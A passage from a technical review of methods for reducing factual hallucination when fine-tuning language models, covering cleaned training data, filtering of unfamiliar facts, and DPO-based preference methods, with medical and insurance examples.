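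Some fabrications lead to further mistakes. In tests by Dsouza and colleagues, models that had invented a product then asked the underwriter for irrelevant information about it.

Insurance also has pairs of terms that are easy to confuse. In life insurance, the sum assured is what the policy pays on death, and the cash value is what customers receive if they give up the policy early. An answer that swaps them can quote a real figure from the right policy and still mislead the customer badly. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to build wrong options for training questions.

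Hegselmann and colleagues allow general advice that isn't in the source, such as telling patients to take their medicines as prescribed or to contact a doctor if symptoms get worse, as long as it is correct. Under their protocol, telling a patient who has had a seizure that driving is fine counts as an error, even if the notes don't mention driving. A similar rule for insurance would allow advice to turn off the water and photograph the damage, but not a remark about what home insurers usually pay for.

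### True statements that lose their conditions

None of the eleven labels covers a statement that became false because its condition was left out. The protocol has annotators mark words that should not be there, so they have nothing obvious to mark when something is missing.

The answers to many insurance questions depend on conditions in the policy. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested models on a Chubb hospital policy that excludes injuries arising from police service. One question concerned an off-duty police officer whose son bit his ankle. The exclusion did not apply because the injury was unrelated to police work, but DeepSeek-R1 got the question wrong in all ten trials. We would expect this error if the model read the clause as excluding every injury to a police officer. Another model answered correctly in nine of ten trials.

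*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines a broader form of the problem in reports that models write from many sources. The paper calls a claim "smoothed" if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, at least some of which support part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. Often the claim turns a result from one setting into a general rule. Other smoothed claims combine separate findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested, or present an open question as settled.

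Ordinary claim checking tends to miss smoothing because the cited sources support part of the claim. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore search every cited document twice, once for support and once for anything that limits or contradicts the claim. A model groups the results by topic and scores the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). On ResearcherBench, the largest of their four test sets, the share of claims scoring 3 or more was 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 52 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research.

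These rates are rough. Two annotators who scored 73 of the claims gave the same score only 58 per cent of the time. One of them agreed with the model on 62 per cent of the claims it scored 3 or above. The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the percentages.

Part of the cause seems to be that the models rarely read their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 per cent of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned, which for Luna was mostly short snippets. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet 5. The documents or the instructions alone reduced this share much less.

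This matters for training because developers often have a model write the example answers. If it writes them from search snippets, it will probably leave out conditions, and the model trained on those answers will learn to do the same. Supplying the whole policy or guideline and asking explicitly for the conditions should help. Singha Roy and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which Peters and Chin-Yee found that model-written summaries of scientific texts were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise as human-written ones. Replacing human examples with generated ones may therefore make this fault worse.

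### Cleaning 100 patient summaries

Hegselmann and colleagues also tested whether cleaning the training examples makes a model more faithful. They used records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where doctors write departing patients a short plain-language summary of their stay. The researchers randomly picked 100 of these summaries from a pool with fairly short notes and fairly long summaries, and paired each with the "brief hospital course", a section of the notes in which doctors record the main events of the stay for other medical staff. A model trained on these pairs learns to turn the hospital course into a summary for the patient.

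Two sixth-year medical students, both co-authors, compared every summary with its hospital course. They marked each error separately, selecting the fewest consecutive words that would have to change to make the statement correct. After practising on 12 examples, they worked separately, then resolved their differences by discussion. The work took each of them 36 hours.

Reviewers found 286 unsupported or wrong items in the summaries, nearly three per summary. Only 15 contradicted the hospital course, and none contradicted general medical knowledge. The rest were unsupported: 76 miscellaneous words and phrases, 52 conditions, 35 times, 34 medicines, 29 places, 19 procedures, 18 names, 7 numbers and 1 item classed as "other".

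The team then removed or replaced the marked items by hand, so they had an original and a cleaned version of the same 100 examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, on each version. They also tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning, with either five original examples, five cleaned examples or no examples in its prompt. All five set-ups summarised the same 20 new cases, and the annotators marked the summaries in shuffled order so that they could not tell which model had written each one. The table gives averages per summary.

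| Model | Examples | Unsupported or wrong items | Missing key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning the training examples cut Llama's errors by 40 per cent. Its summaries stayed about the same length and missed about as many key facts as before, so the drop in errors did not come from leaving more out. But medical jargon increased from 1.05 to 1.68 terms per summary.

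Across the 20 summaries, 17 of the 21 errors that disappeared were unsupported conditions, which fell from 16 to 7, or unsupported medicines, which fell from 9 to 1. Miscellaneous words, which include qualifiers such as "mild", fell only from 11 to 10, and contradictions rose from 3 to 4. Cleaning the training examples may therefore do little to reduce subtler additions, though the counts are too small to be sure.

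GPT-4's total errors fell from 14 to 8, a change Hegselmann and colleagues call marginal. It did almost as well with no examples. Five examples in a prompt don't change a strong model's behaviour much, so cleaning them made less difference.

The study is small. If the two sets of 20 Llama summaries are treated as independent samples, the fall from 2.60 to 1.55 is about one and a half standard errors, and researchers usually look for at least two. Comparing the summaries case by case might give stronger evidence of a fall. The annotators also often disagreed at first, with both independently marking only 54 per cent of the final items in the doctors' summaries and 59 per cent in the generated ones.

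The most important limitation is the narrow context. In the larger dataset from which the examples came, the hospital course averages 552 words, about a quarter of the notes written before the summary. A broken collarbone missing from it may well be in the X-ray report, and doctors also tell patients things that nobody wrote down. Many of the 286 items were therefore probably true, and the figure is not an error rate for doctors. The examples are still bad for training, because the X-ray report isn't in the model's input either, so the model learns to state findings that its input doesn't contain. Radiology reports cause the same problem when they compare a scan with earlier ones that are missing from the dataset.

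Marking 100 short summaries took 36 hours of expert time, so it would help if a model could do it. GPT-4 did it poorly. With its best prompt, it found about 21 per cent of the items annotators had marked in the doctors' summaries, and only 20 per cent of what it flagged matched an annotator's mark. Newer models are surely better, but Dsouza and colleagues ran into a related problem in insurance. Their model-based judges caught most inventions but also flagged other faults, such as poor reasoning, so they settled for a detector that looks only for invented products.

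Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE-L could not replace the marking. An older summarisation model trained on tens of thousands of uncleaned summaries scored higher than GPT-4, although the annotators rated GPT-4's summaries better on all five qualities they judged. The older model had learned to reproduce the doctors' summaries closely, including their unsupported content.

### Facts the model never learned

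Checking examples against a document doesn't help when the model has to answer from memory. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with an answer from LIMA, a well-known set of 1,000 hand-picked training examples. The answer cites "Klämbt, 2009" for a statement about the migration of certain brain cells. The citation may be correct, but it is probably too obscure for a model to have learned in pre-training.

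Fine-tuning on an answer that contains a citation raises the probability of that surname and year in that answer. But memorising one obscure citation takes many repetitions. It is easier for the model to learn that good answers contain a surname and a year in brackets, and if it learns only this, it will write citations for topics where it knows of none. On this account, the model learns from the example to answer in detail, without the knowledge that justified the detail.

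Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea with short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They first had to establish which answers the model already knew. They put each question to a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, 170 answers in all. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

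- **Highly known:** the most likely answer was right every time (24 per cent of the questions).
- **Maybe known:** it was right some of the time (23 per cent).
- **Weakly known:** it was never right, but at least one random sample was (17 per cent).
- **Unknown:** no answer was right (36 per cent).

In the main experiment, the training set stayed the same size while the share of facts unknown to the model varied. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pre-training. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at peak accuracy on a separate set of questions, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them did almost no harm. After 50 passes, it had learned them all, and its answers to the test questions were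 worse.

The relationship was close to linear:

Accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

Accuracy therefore falls by about 0.8 percentage points for each tenth of the training set that consists of unknown facts, once the model has learned them. Learning these facts also hurt accuracy on other types of question. For example, the model became worse at naming founders after learning unfamiliar facts about where places are located.

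Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on each group of facts separately. The table gives its accuracy in per cent:

| Training examples | All test questions, stopping early | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

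After 50 training passes on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the questions it had once answered reliably wrong. Training on facts that the model only sometimes got right gave the highest overall accuracy, so a filter that keeps only facts it reliably gets right is too strict.

The researchers tried three remedies. Stopping training early and filtering out the unknown examples both avoided most of the damage. The third was to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training examples were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0 to 61.8 per cent, but the model answered only 58.7 per cent of all questions. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43 to 36 per cent and wrong ones from 57 to 22 per cent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

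The experiment used one model and one-line answers, and Gekhman and colleagues warned that filtering still needed testing on longer text. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the effect in three open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In its main example, accuracy on well-known facts rose to 93 per cent while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned new facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when the training set contained only known facts.

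Kaplan and colleagues give a different explanation from the one above. They conclude that interference is a main driver, meaning that new facts overwrite stored facts about similar things. They taught models invented facts about two kinds of names, some that looked like real places and some that were random strings of characters. If the harm came from a general habit of answering, both kinds should have caused it. But a model that had learned that the fictional city of "Bergadena" is in Greece began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan, while even a million facts about random strings did almost no damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also describes research in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

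Both explanations can be partly right. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right, so their experiments don't settle why a model makes up a citation when it never knew the real one. If interference matters in insurance, the riskiest training facts would be those about products that closely resemble existing ones, such as a new edition of a home policy.

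Two other methods reduce interference without changing the training examples. Self-distillation penalises the model when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy. This cut the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. The second method updates only the attention layers, which relate words to one another. The model then learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and kept 93 per cent accuracy on the old ones. Both methods also reduced forgetting on 15,000 ordinary training examples.

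### Cutting unfamiliar claims from long answers

Wu and colleagues brought filtering to long answers. Their method, UNIT-cut, removes single claims instead of whole examples, and it works in three steps.

First, a program splits each example answer into claims and estimates how unsure the model is of each one. At every token of a claim, it looks at the alternatives to which the model gives the highest probability. A second model sorts them into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it and those that are irrelevant. The program then calculates:

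- Token score = probability of alternatives with the same meaning ÷ probability of alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning
- Uncertainty of the claim = 1 − the product of its token scores

For the claim that Paris has 2 million inhabitants, if the model gives "2" a probability of 0.3 and other figures a combined probability of 0.6, the score for "2" is 0.3/0.9, or one third. If the rest of the claim is certain, the whole claim's uncertainty is two thirds.

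Second, the method labels the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset as unfamiliar. Third, a language model rewrites each answer using only the remaining claims. If no claims remain, the new answer is an apology. The developer then fine-tunes on the new answers.

Wu and colleagues tested UNIT-cut mainly on LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers in seven fields, including biomedicine and finance. They fine-tuned two models and checked the claims in the models' biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects. With the full LFRQA set, UNIT-cut raised the share of true claims in Llama 3.1 8B's biographies from 50 to 71 per cent, and in its descriptions from 74 to 89 per cent. The gains for the larger Qwen2.5 14B were 5 and 2 percentage points. Truthfulness rose in every combination of model and dataset, even though the claims UNIT-cut removed came from carefully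 written answers and were presumably mostly true.

Answers often became less informative. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more informative than one from a model trained on LIMA. Llama's score fell in all 16 comparisons, by 6 to 18 points, while Qwen's fell in five and rose in eleven. These scores probably overstate what a reader would lose, because Wu and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore whether the answers were true, so an answer lost points for dropping an invented detail just as it did for dropping a real one. UNIT-ref, a variant, keeps all the claims and adds a list of the doubtful ones.

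*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared UNIT-cut with other methods under the same conditions, using 3,468 general training examples and the small model Qwen3 4B. It also introduced two methods. Evidence Rewrite has the base model write the answer and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and asks the base model five questions about each claim, with two attempts at each question. It keeps a claim if at least two questions get an answer that matches the claim and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.

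| Training examples | Supported claims, 500 mixed subjects | Share supported | Supported claims, 500 biographies | Share supported | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8,059 | 76.6% | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
| UNIT-cut | 8,111 | 81.2% | 5,043 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 7,842 | 80.1% | 3,663 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | 84.2% | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |

The shares leave out claims that the verifier could not settle, so they are higher than precision as defined earlier. UNIT-cut's gains were much smaller than those Wu and colleagues reported for Llama, but it lost almost no supported claims, so a modest amount of cutting may do little harm. Recall Rewrite was the most precise, but it halved the number of supported claims in the biographies and declined half of the requests to write one. Nearly all the refusals concerned people the ordinary model had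 invented things about. FLAME, which uses the base model's own answers as examples without checking them, did slightly worse than training on the unchanged data.

Becker and colleagues also tested Alibaba's fully trained version of Qwen3 4B. Its shares of supported claims were 85.9 and 60.5 per cent, slightly above Recall Rewrite's, and it made far more supported claims. Training on a few thousand carefully selected examples therefore came close to a full commercial training process on precision but not on coverage.

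### Delete, rewrite or add the evidence

What to do with a flawed example depends mainly on whether the missing evidence exists and whether the model will have it in use.

If a discharge summary gives an apixaban dose that is absent from the hospital course but present in the medication chart, the best fix is to add the chart to the input, so that the example teaches the model to look the dose up. This works only if the hospital will also give the model the chart in practice, because otherwise the model will have learned to state a dose but will have no source for it.

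When the evidence doesn't exist or won't be available, the example needs rewriting. Often it's enough to cut a few unsupported words, such as the dose, and keep the rest. If the example left out a condition, the condition has to be added back, so "the policy covers burst pipes" becomes "the policy covers burst pipes unless the home has been empty for more than 30 days". Rewriting keeps the useful part of the example, which probably explains why Llama missed no more key facts after the cleaning than before. A language model can rewrite examples cheaply, but it can add errors, so an expert should check a sample against the source.

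Deleting the whole example takes the least work but discards the most data. Hegselmann and colleagues' summaries had nearly three marked items each, so deletion would have left few examples. Deletion also tends to remove long and complicated cases, because they contain more claims that can be wrong. It makes sense when little of the answer would survive a rewrite, or when there is so much data that the losses don't matter. NOVA, a method that *PRISM* (2026) describes, filters whole examples by how familiar they are to the model. When a check finds that a question and answer built from insurance FAQs are inconsistent, Zhu and colleagues move the pair into the data that trains the model to decline.

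Filtering out facts the base model doesn't already know works for general knowledge, but not for facts about one customer or patient. No base model has learned the limit in a particular household's policy, so the filter would remove the fact the customer asked about. These examples should include the policy wording in the input, so that the model can read the limit rather than recall it.

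## Training on pairs of better and worse supported answers

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, preference training shows a model what to avoid as well as what to write. For factuality, a verifier can pick the better supported answer in each pair, so developers don't have to pay people to compare answers.

### The FactTune procedure

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, known as FactTune. It has four steps:

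1. **Sample.** The model answers each question several times, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
2. **Score.** GPT-3.5 splits each answer into claims, and a smaller model checks each claim against Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, which is its precision.
3. **Pair.** Any two answers to the same question make a pair, and the one with the higher score counts as better. Ties are dropped.
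4. **Train.** The model first learns to imitate all the sampled answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the pairs follows.

The medical training set covered 150 common conditions with six questions about each, such as the symptoms of a stroke. Six answers to a question make 15 possible pairs, so the 900 questions gave up to 13,500 pairs with no human labelling. The verifier is needed only during training, and afterwards the model answers from memory as usual.

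### The DPO loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For one pair, the DPO loss is:

Loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(w | x) / π₀(w | x) ) − log( π(l | x) / π₀(l | x) ) ] )

- x is the question, w is the better answer and l is the worse one.
- π(w | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer w after question x, and π(l | x) is the same for l.
- π₀ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began.
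- β is a positive constant. The larger it is, the more closely training holds the model to the reference.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- log is the natural logarithm.

Training minimises the average loss over all the pairs. In effect, DPO treats β × log(π / π₀) as the model's score for an answer, so it doesn't need a separate reward model. It assumes that the chance that one answer is preferred to another is σ of the difference between their scores.

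In the earlier answer about painkillers for a patient on apixaban, the guidelines support nine of the 12 claims, so it scores 0.75. If the model's second attempt also contains 12 claims and the guidelines support six, it scores 0.50. The first answer then becomes w and the second l.

When DPO starts, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one. The bracket becomes log 2 + log 2, or 1.39. With β at 0.1, a common setting, σ(0.139) is 0.535 and the loss falls to 0.63.

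The scores of 0.75 and 0.50 only determine which answer is w. They don't appear in the formula, so a pair with a small gap between its scores counts as much as a pair with a large one. The formula also treats each answer as a single block of text, so DPO promotes the three unsupported claims in the better answer along with the nine supported ones.

### Wikipedia or the model's own confidence

Tian and colleagues also tried scoring answers without any reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim in an answer into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the base model replied to it 20 times. If 18 of the 20 replies were "the cello", the claim scored 0.9. The answer's score was the average of its claims' scores.

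This works to the extent that models are more consistent about things they know. But the score depends only on how often the most common reply comes up, whether or not it matches the claim. A biography that called Yo-Yo Ma a flautist would also get 0.9 for that claim.

The table shows the 2023 results on questions about 50 medical conditions that were not in the training set. The counts are averages per answer, and a supported claim was counted only if it was also relevant to the question.

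| Model | Training | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | Supervised only | 10.75 | 6.31 | 63.0% |
| Llama 1 7B | Pairs scored by confidence | 12.31 | 6.88 | 64.2% |
| Llama 1 7B | Pairs scored against Wikipedia | 10.88 | 4.50 | 70.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Supervised only | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Pairs scored by confidence | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4% |
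| Llama 2 7B | Pairs scored against Wikipedia | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |

Scoring against Wikipedia worked better for both models. It nearly halved the number of unsupported claims in Llama 2's answers and slightly raised the number of supported ones. Some advantage was to be expected, since the test also used Wikipedia as its evidence. Paid raters, also using Wikipedia, counted the errors in some of Llama 1's medical answers and found that the share of correct facts had risen from 66 to 84 per cent.

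The gain was smaller when Tian and colleagues started from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained on human preferences. The share of supported claims in its medical answers rose from 63.6 to 68.2 per cent with Wikipedia scoring, but only to 64.5 per cent with confidence scoring. These figures are probably more relevant, since most developers today start from a model already trained this way.

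Confidence scoring is attractive where no good reference text exists, but it works poorly for insurance. A model may answer 20 times out of 20 that a home policy pays for finding a leak because most policies do, so its confidence is not evidence of what the customer's own policy covers.

### When three claims beat twenty

Suppose one answer makes three claims, all supported, and another makes 20, of which 18 are supported. The scores are 1.0 and 0.9, so FactTune ranks the first answer higher. A patient would nearly always be better off with the second, which has 15 more supported claims and only two unsupported ones. A model trained on many such pairs can learn to make fewer claims.

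A score that accounts for coverage reverses the order. With K set to 20, the short answer has an F1@K of 0.26 and the long one has 0.90.

The flaw did little harm in the medical experiment, perhaps because all the sampled answers were short paragraphs. It may have had some effect elsewhere. Llama 1's supported claims fell from 13.8 to 10.6 per biography after training on confidence-scored pairs of biographies.

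### FLAME: pairs from the model's own answers

Getting the better answers from a stronger source may not improve the pairs. Lin, Gao and colleagues tested this in *FLAME* (2024), using biographies and Llama 2 7B. They let the model look things up while it wrote some of the training answers, which made those answers much more accurate. They then trained the model to write biographies without looking anything up.

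| Training | FActScore | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt only) | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Supervised, on its own answers | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised, on answers written with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, its own better answers over its own worse ones | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, answers written with retrieval over its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

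The preferred answers in the last row were the most accurate in the experiment, but training on them made the model far worse. As with unfamiliar facts in supervised fine-tuning, the model probably learns to give such details without learning the facts.

An insurer would make this mistake if it trained its chatbot to prefer an underwriter's answers, written while consulting the policy, over the chatbot's own attempts, but didn't include the policy text with the training questions.

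FLAME therefore takes both answers in each factuality pair from the model itself. It also deals with a conflict between factuality and helpfulness. Lin and colleagues found that ordinary preference training, which rewards helpful answers, raised Llama 2 70B's unsupported claims from 26.8 to 35.0 per biography. Training on factuality pairs alone reduced them to 23.9 but improved helpfulness less than ordinary preference training did.

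FLAME uses both kinds of pair. The model first sorts requests into those that need facts, such as a history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig on the moon. FLAME uses factuality pairs only for the first group. It discards any factuality pair whose answers differ too much in helpfulness, which should remove many cases where a very short answer is ranked above a useful one.

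The full FLAME method, which also changes the supervised stage, raised the FActScore for biographies from 42.3 with ordinary training to 47.9. The resulting model was about as helpful as the ordinarily trained one, winning 51.2 per cent of comparisons between them. The base model had scored 53.1 with only five example biographies in its prompt, so FLAME recovered about half of what ordinary training had lost. When Becker and colleagues retested FLAME's supervised stage, it brought no gain.

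### Mask-DPO: ignoring the misleading sentences

In the example pair, DPO raises the probability of three unsupported claims because they are in the better answer, and lowers the probability of six supported claims because they are in the worse one. If each claim is one sentence, DPO moves the probability of nine of the 24 sentences in the wrong direction.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove those nine from the calculation. The logarithm for a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms for its sentences:

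log( π(w | x) / π₀(w | x) ) = Σ log( π(sᵢ | x, earlier sentences) / π₀(sᵢ | x, earlier sentences) )

where sᵢ is the i-th sentence of w. Mask-DPO keeps only the correct sentences in the sum for the better answer and only the incorrect ones in the sum for the worse answer. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 others. They used a model called ANAH-v2 to assess every sentence, both to build the training pairs and to score the test answers.

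| Training | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's own | 461 | 476 | 49.2% |
| DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% |

Ordinary DPO more than halved the errors but added no correct sentences. The mask reduced errors further and raised the number of correct sentences by about a fifth, as expected once training stopped penalising true statements.

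The size of the improvement depends heavily on the evaluation method. Measured by FActScore, which was not used to build these pairs, the share of supported claims rose from 19.4 per cent to 23.4 per cent with DPO and 25.6 per cent with the mask. The methods rank in the same order as before, but the gain with the mask is about six points instead of 28. Gu and colleagues also report gains on biography questions, which were not part of the training.

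Their experiments also support FLAME's main finding. When they gave the model a reference document while it wrote the better answers but not the worse ones, the share of correct sentences fell to 39.4 per cent, below its starting level. Pairs written by a different model helped, but less than pairs the model wrote itself.

### ACPO: agreement in place of a verifier

Checking claims is expensive, and many fields lack a good reference text. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* that FactTune would have needed two million calls to GPT-3.5 on their training data. Their method, ACPO, uses only the model itself and a small program that compares the meanings of sentences.

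The model answers each question 30 times, and a program groups sentences that mean roughly the same thing. Each sentence in a large group adds one point to its answer's score, and each sentence in a small group subtracts one. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form the pair. Unlike FactTune's confidence score, this method checks whether the answer's own statement is the one that recurs.

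Using a total also avoids the problem with short answers. If agreement matched support exactly, the answer with 18 of 20 claims supported would score 18 − 2 = 16, and the answer with all three claims supported would score 3.

ACPO raised the FActScore of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, from 41.7 to 51.8 on biographies. FactAlign, which learns from claims checked against Wikipedia, reached 47.1. Across two models and two sets of questions, ACPO beat FactAlign in three of the four comparisons, and its average score across all four was about two points higher. Phi-3 Mini made fewer claims after the training, 67 per biography instead of 88, while Llama 3 8B made slightly more.

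Brevity alone doesn't explain the gain, because dropping claims improves accuracy only if the dropped claims are less accurate than the rest. Chen and colleagues also trained Phi-3 Mini to prefer the shortest of its answers. It then made only 10.6 claims per biography, but its FActScore was almost unchanged at 42.8.

The method's weakness is that a model can repeat the same mistake 30 times. A second round of ACPO raised the average agreement score from 1.3 to 2.3 but lowered the FActScore from 51.8 to 48.2. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the training questions. A developer without an outside verifier would have seen the rise in agreement but not the drop in accuracy.

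### F-DPO: correcting pairs that prefer a false answer

Many developers already have large collections of preference pairs, in which people or models picked the preferred answer for its general quality. Some of the preferred answers are false. If raters preferred the reply that promised £5,000 under clause 7.3 to one that said there was no such cover, DPO will train the chatbot to make that promise.

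Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) repair such collections with a method called F-DPO, described in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They had GPT-4o-mini label every answer in a public collection as factual or hallucinated, and added answers with planted errors. If the preferred answer in a pair is false and the other is true, F-DPO swaps them. If both are true or both are false, it keeps the original order.

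F-DPO also changes the loss for pairs with one true and one false answer by subtracting a constant, set at 100 in the main tests, from the bracket in the DPO formula. Ordinary DPO makes smaller updates on a pair once the model clearly favours the better answer. With the constant, the updates stay at nearly full strength.

The share of Qwen3 8B's answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality fell from 42.4 per cent to 8.4 per cent. Ordinary DPO on the same collection reduced it only to 30.2 per cent. Swapping alone reduced it to 28.0 per cent and the constant alone to 15.0 per cent, so the constant accounted for most of the reduction.

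Ordinary DPO made the rate worse in five of the seven models tested. This is good evidence that preference training on general quality can reduce factuality, at least on data like these. F-DPO improved the rate in six of the seven. The exception was Gemma 2 2B, whose rate rose from 9.8 to 11.6 per cent.

These rates call for some caution because GPT-4o-mini labelled the training data and marked the test, so its systematic errors would affect both. The researchers report a correlation of 0.8 with human judgements on a sample, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out shared errors.

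Chaduvula and colleagues also acknowledge that a label of true or false cannot express a missing caveat, which is a serious limitation for insurance.

### Earlier scans that the model never saw

Radiologists usually compare a new chest X-ray with the patient's previous ones, so their reports often contain words such as "unchanged" and "worsened". A model trained on these reports uses the same words even when it has only one image. If it writes "Cardiac size is unchanged", the comparison is made up, and the doctor can't tell from it whether the heart is enlarged.

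Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, used DPO specifically to stop models from inventing earlier scans. Their worse answers were 19,806 real reports that mentioned earlier scans. Their better answers were the same reports after GPT-4 had removed the comparisons, for example by changing "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present".

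The two versions of a report are mostly identical, so the researchers also tried giving less weight to the lines that needed no editing. In the table, the accuracy score (RadGraph-F1) measures how closely the findings match those in the radiologist's original report, and higher is better. The last column comes from two experts' review of 33 cases.

| Training | Lines per report that mention an earlier scan | Accuracy score | Reports with a clinically significant error |
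|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original reports | 1.34 | 0.201 | 64% |
| Supervised, on the edited reports | 1.28 | 0.260 | 61% |
| DPO, all lines equal | 0.42 | 0.194 | 64% |
| DPO, unedited lines at half weight | 0.28 | 0.175 | 85% |
| DPO, unedited lines ignored | 0.39 | 0.197 | 70% |

DPO cut the invented comparisons by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. Two of the three versions had little effect on accuracy. The one that removed the most comparisons had the lowest accuracy score, and experts found significant errors in about seven more of its 33 reports than in those from the model before DPO. The sample is small, but both measures suggest that this version was less accurate.

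Supervised fine-tuning on the edited reports barely reduced comparisons with earlier scans, whereas cleaned examples cut errors by 40 per cent in Hegselmann and colleagues' study. The quality of the cleaning may explain the difference. Medical students cleaned the summaries in that study by hand, while GPT-4 edited the reports and left in about 40 per cent of the comparisons. A model trained to imitate the edited reports will learn to write such comparisons too. DPO learns from the difference between the original and edited reports, which consists almost entirely of removed comparisons.

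The better report contains no facts that the worse one lacks, so unlike the biographies written with retrieval, these pairs don't reward unfamiliar detail. That may be why the training worked even though the model wrote neither report. An insurer could build similar pairs by removing invented clauses from otherwise good answers.

The experiment also shows that such a repair can be narrow. Nearly two thirds of the reports had a clinically significant error before the training, and the training didn't reduce that share.

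### LEAF: fact-checked answers to medical questions

*LEAF* (Tran, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces Wikipedia with a mainly medical collection of sources, including research abstracts and textbooks. Its verifier splits an answer into statements, runs three searches for each and calculates the share that the sources support. Llama 3 8B answered each training question five times, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

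They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on only the answers in which every statement was supported. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of medical questions.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's own | 62.7% |
| Supervised, on answers that passed LEAF's verifier | 67.5% |
| Pairs ranked by a general reward model | 64.8% |
| Pairs ranked by LEAF's verifier | 67.5% |

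The verifier made a clear difference, but training on pairs worked no better than imitating the answers that passed it. The test measures whether the model picked the right option, which the model may do for partly false reasons.

Tran and colleagues also adapted a model to 208 of a healthcare company's private documents, raising its factuality score from 0.438 to 0.803. This is the closest parallel here to an insurer adapting a model to its own policies. But they trained the model on the documents and then on instructions before applying DPO, so it is unclear from this figure how much the pairs contributed. Such a model would need retraining whenever the documents changed.

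### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clinical tasks

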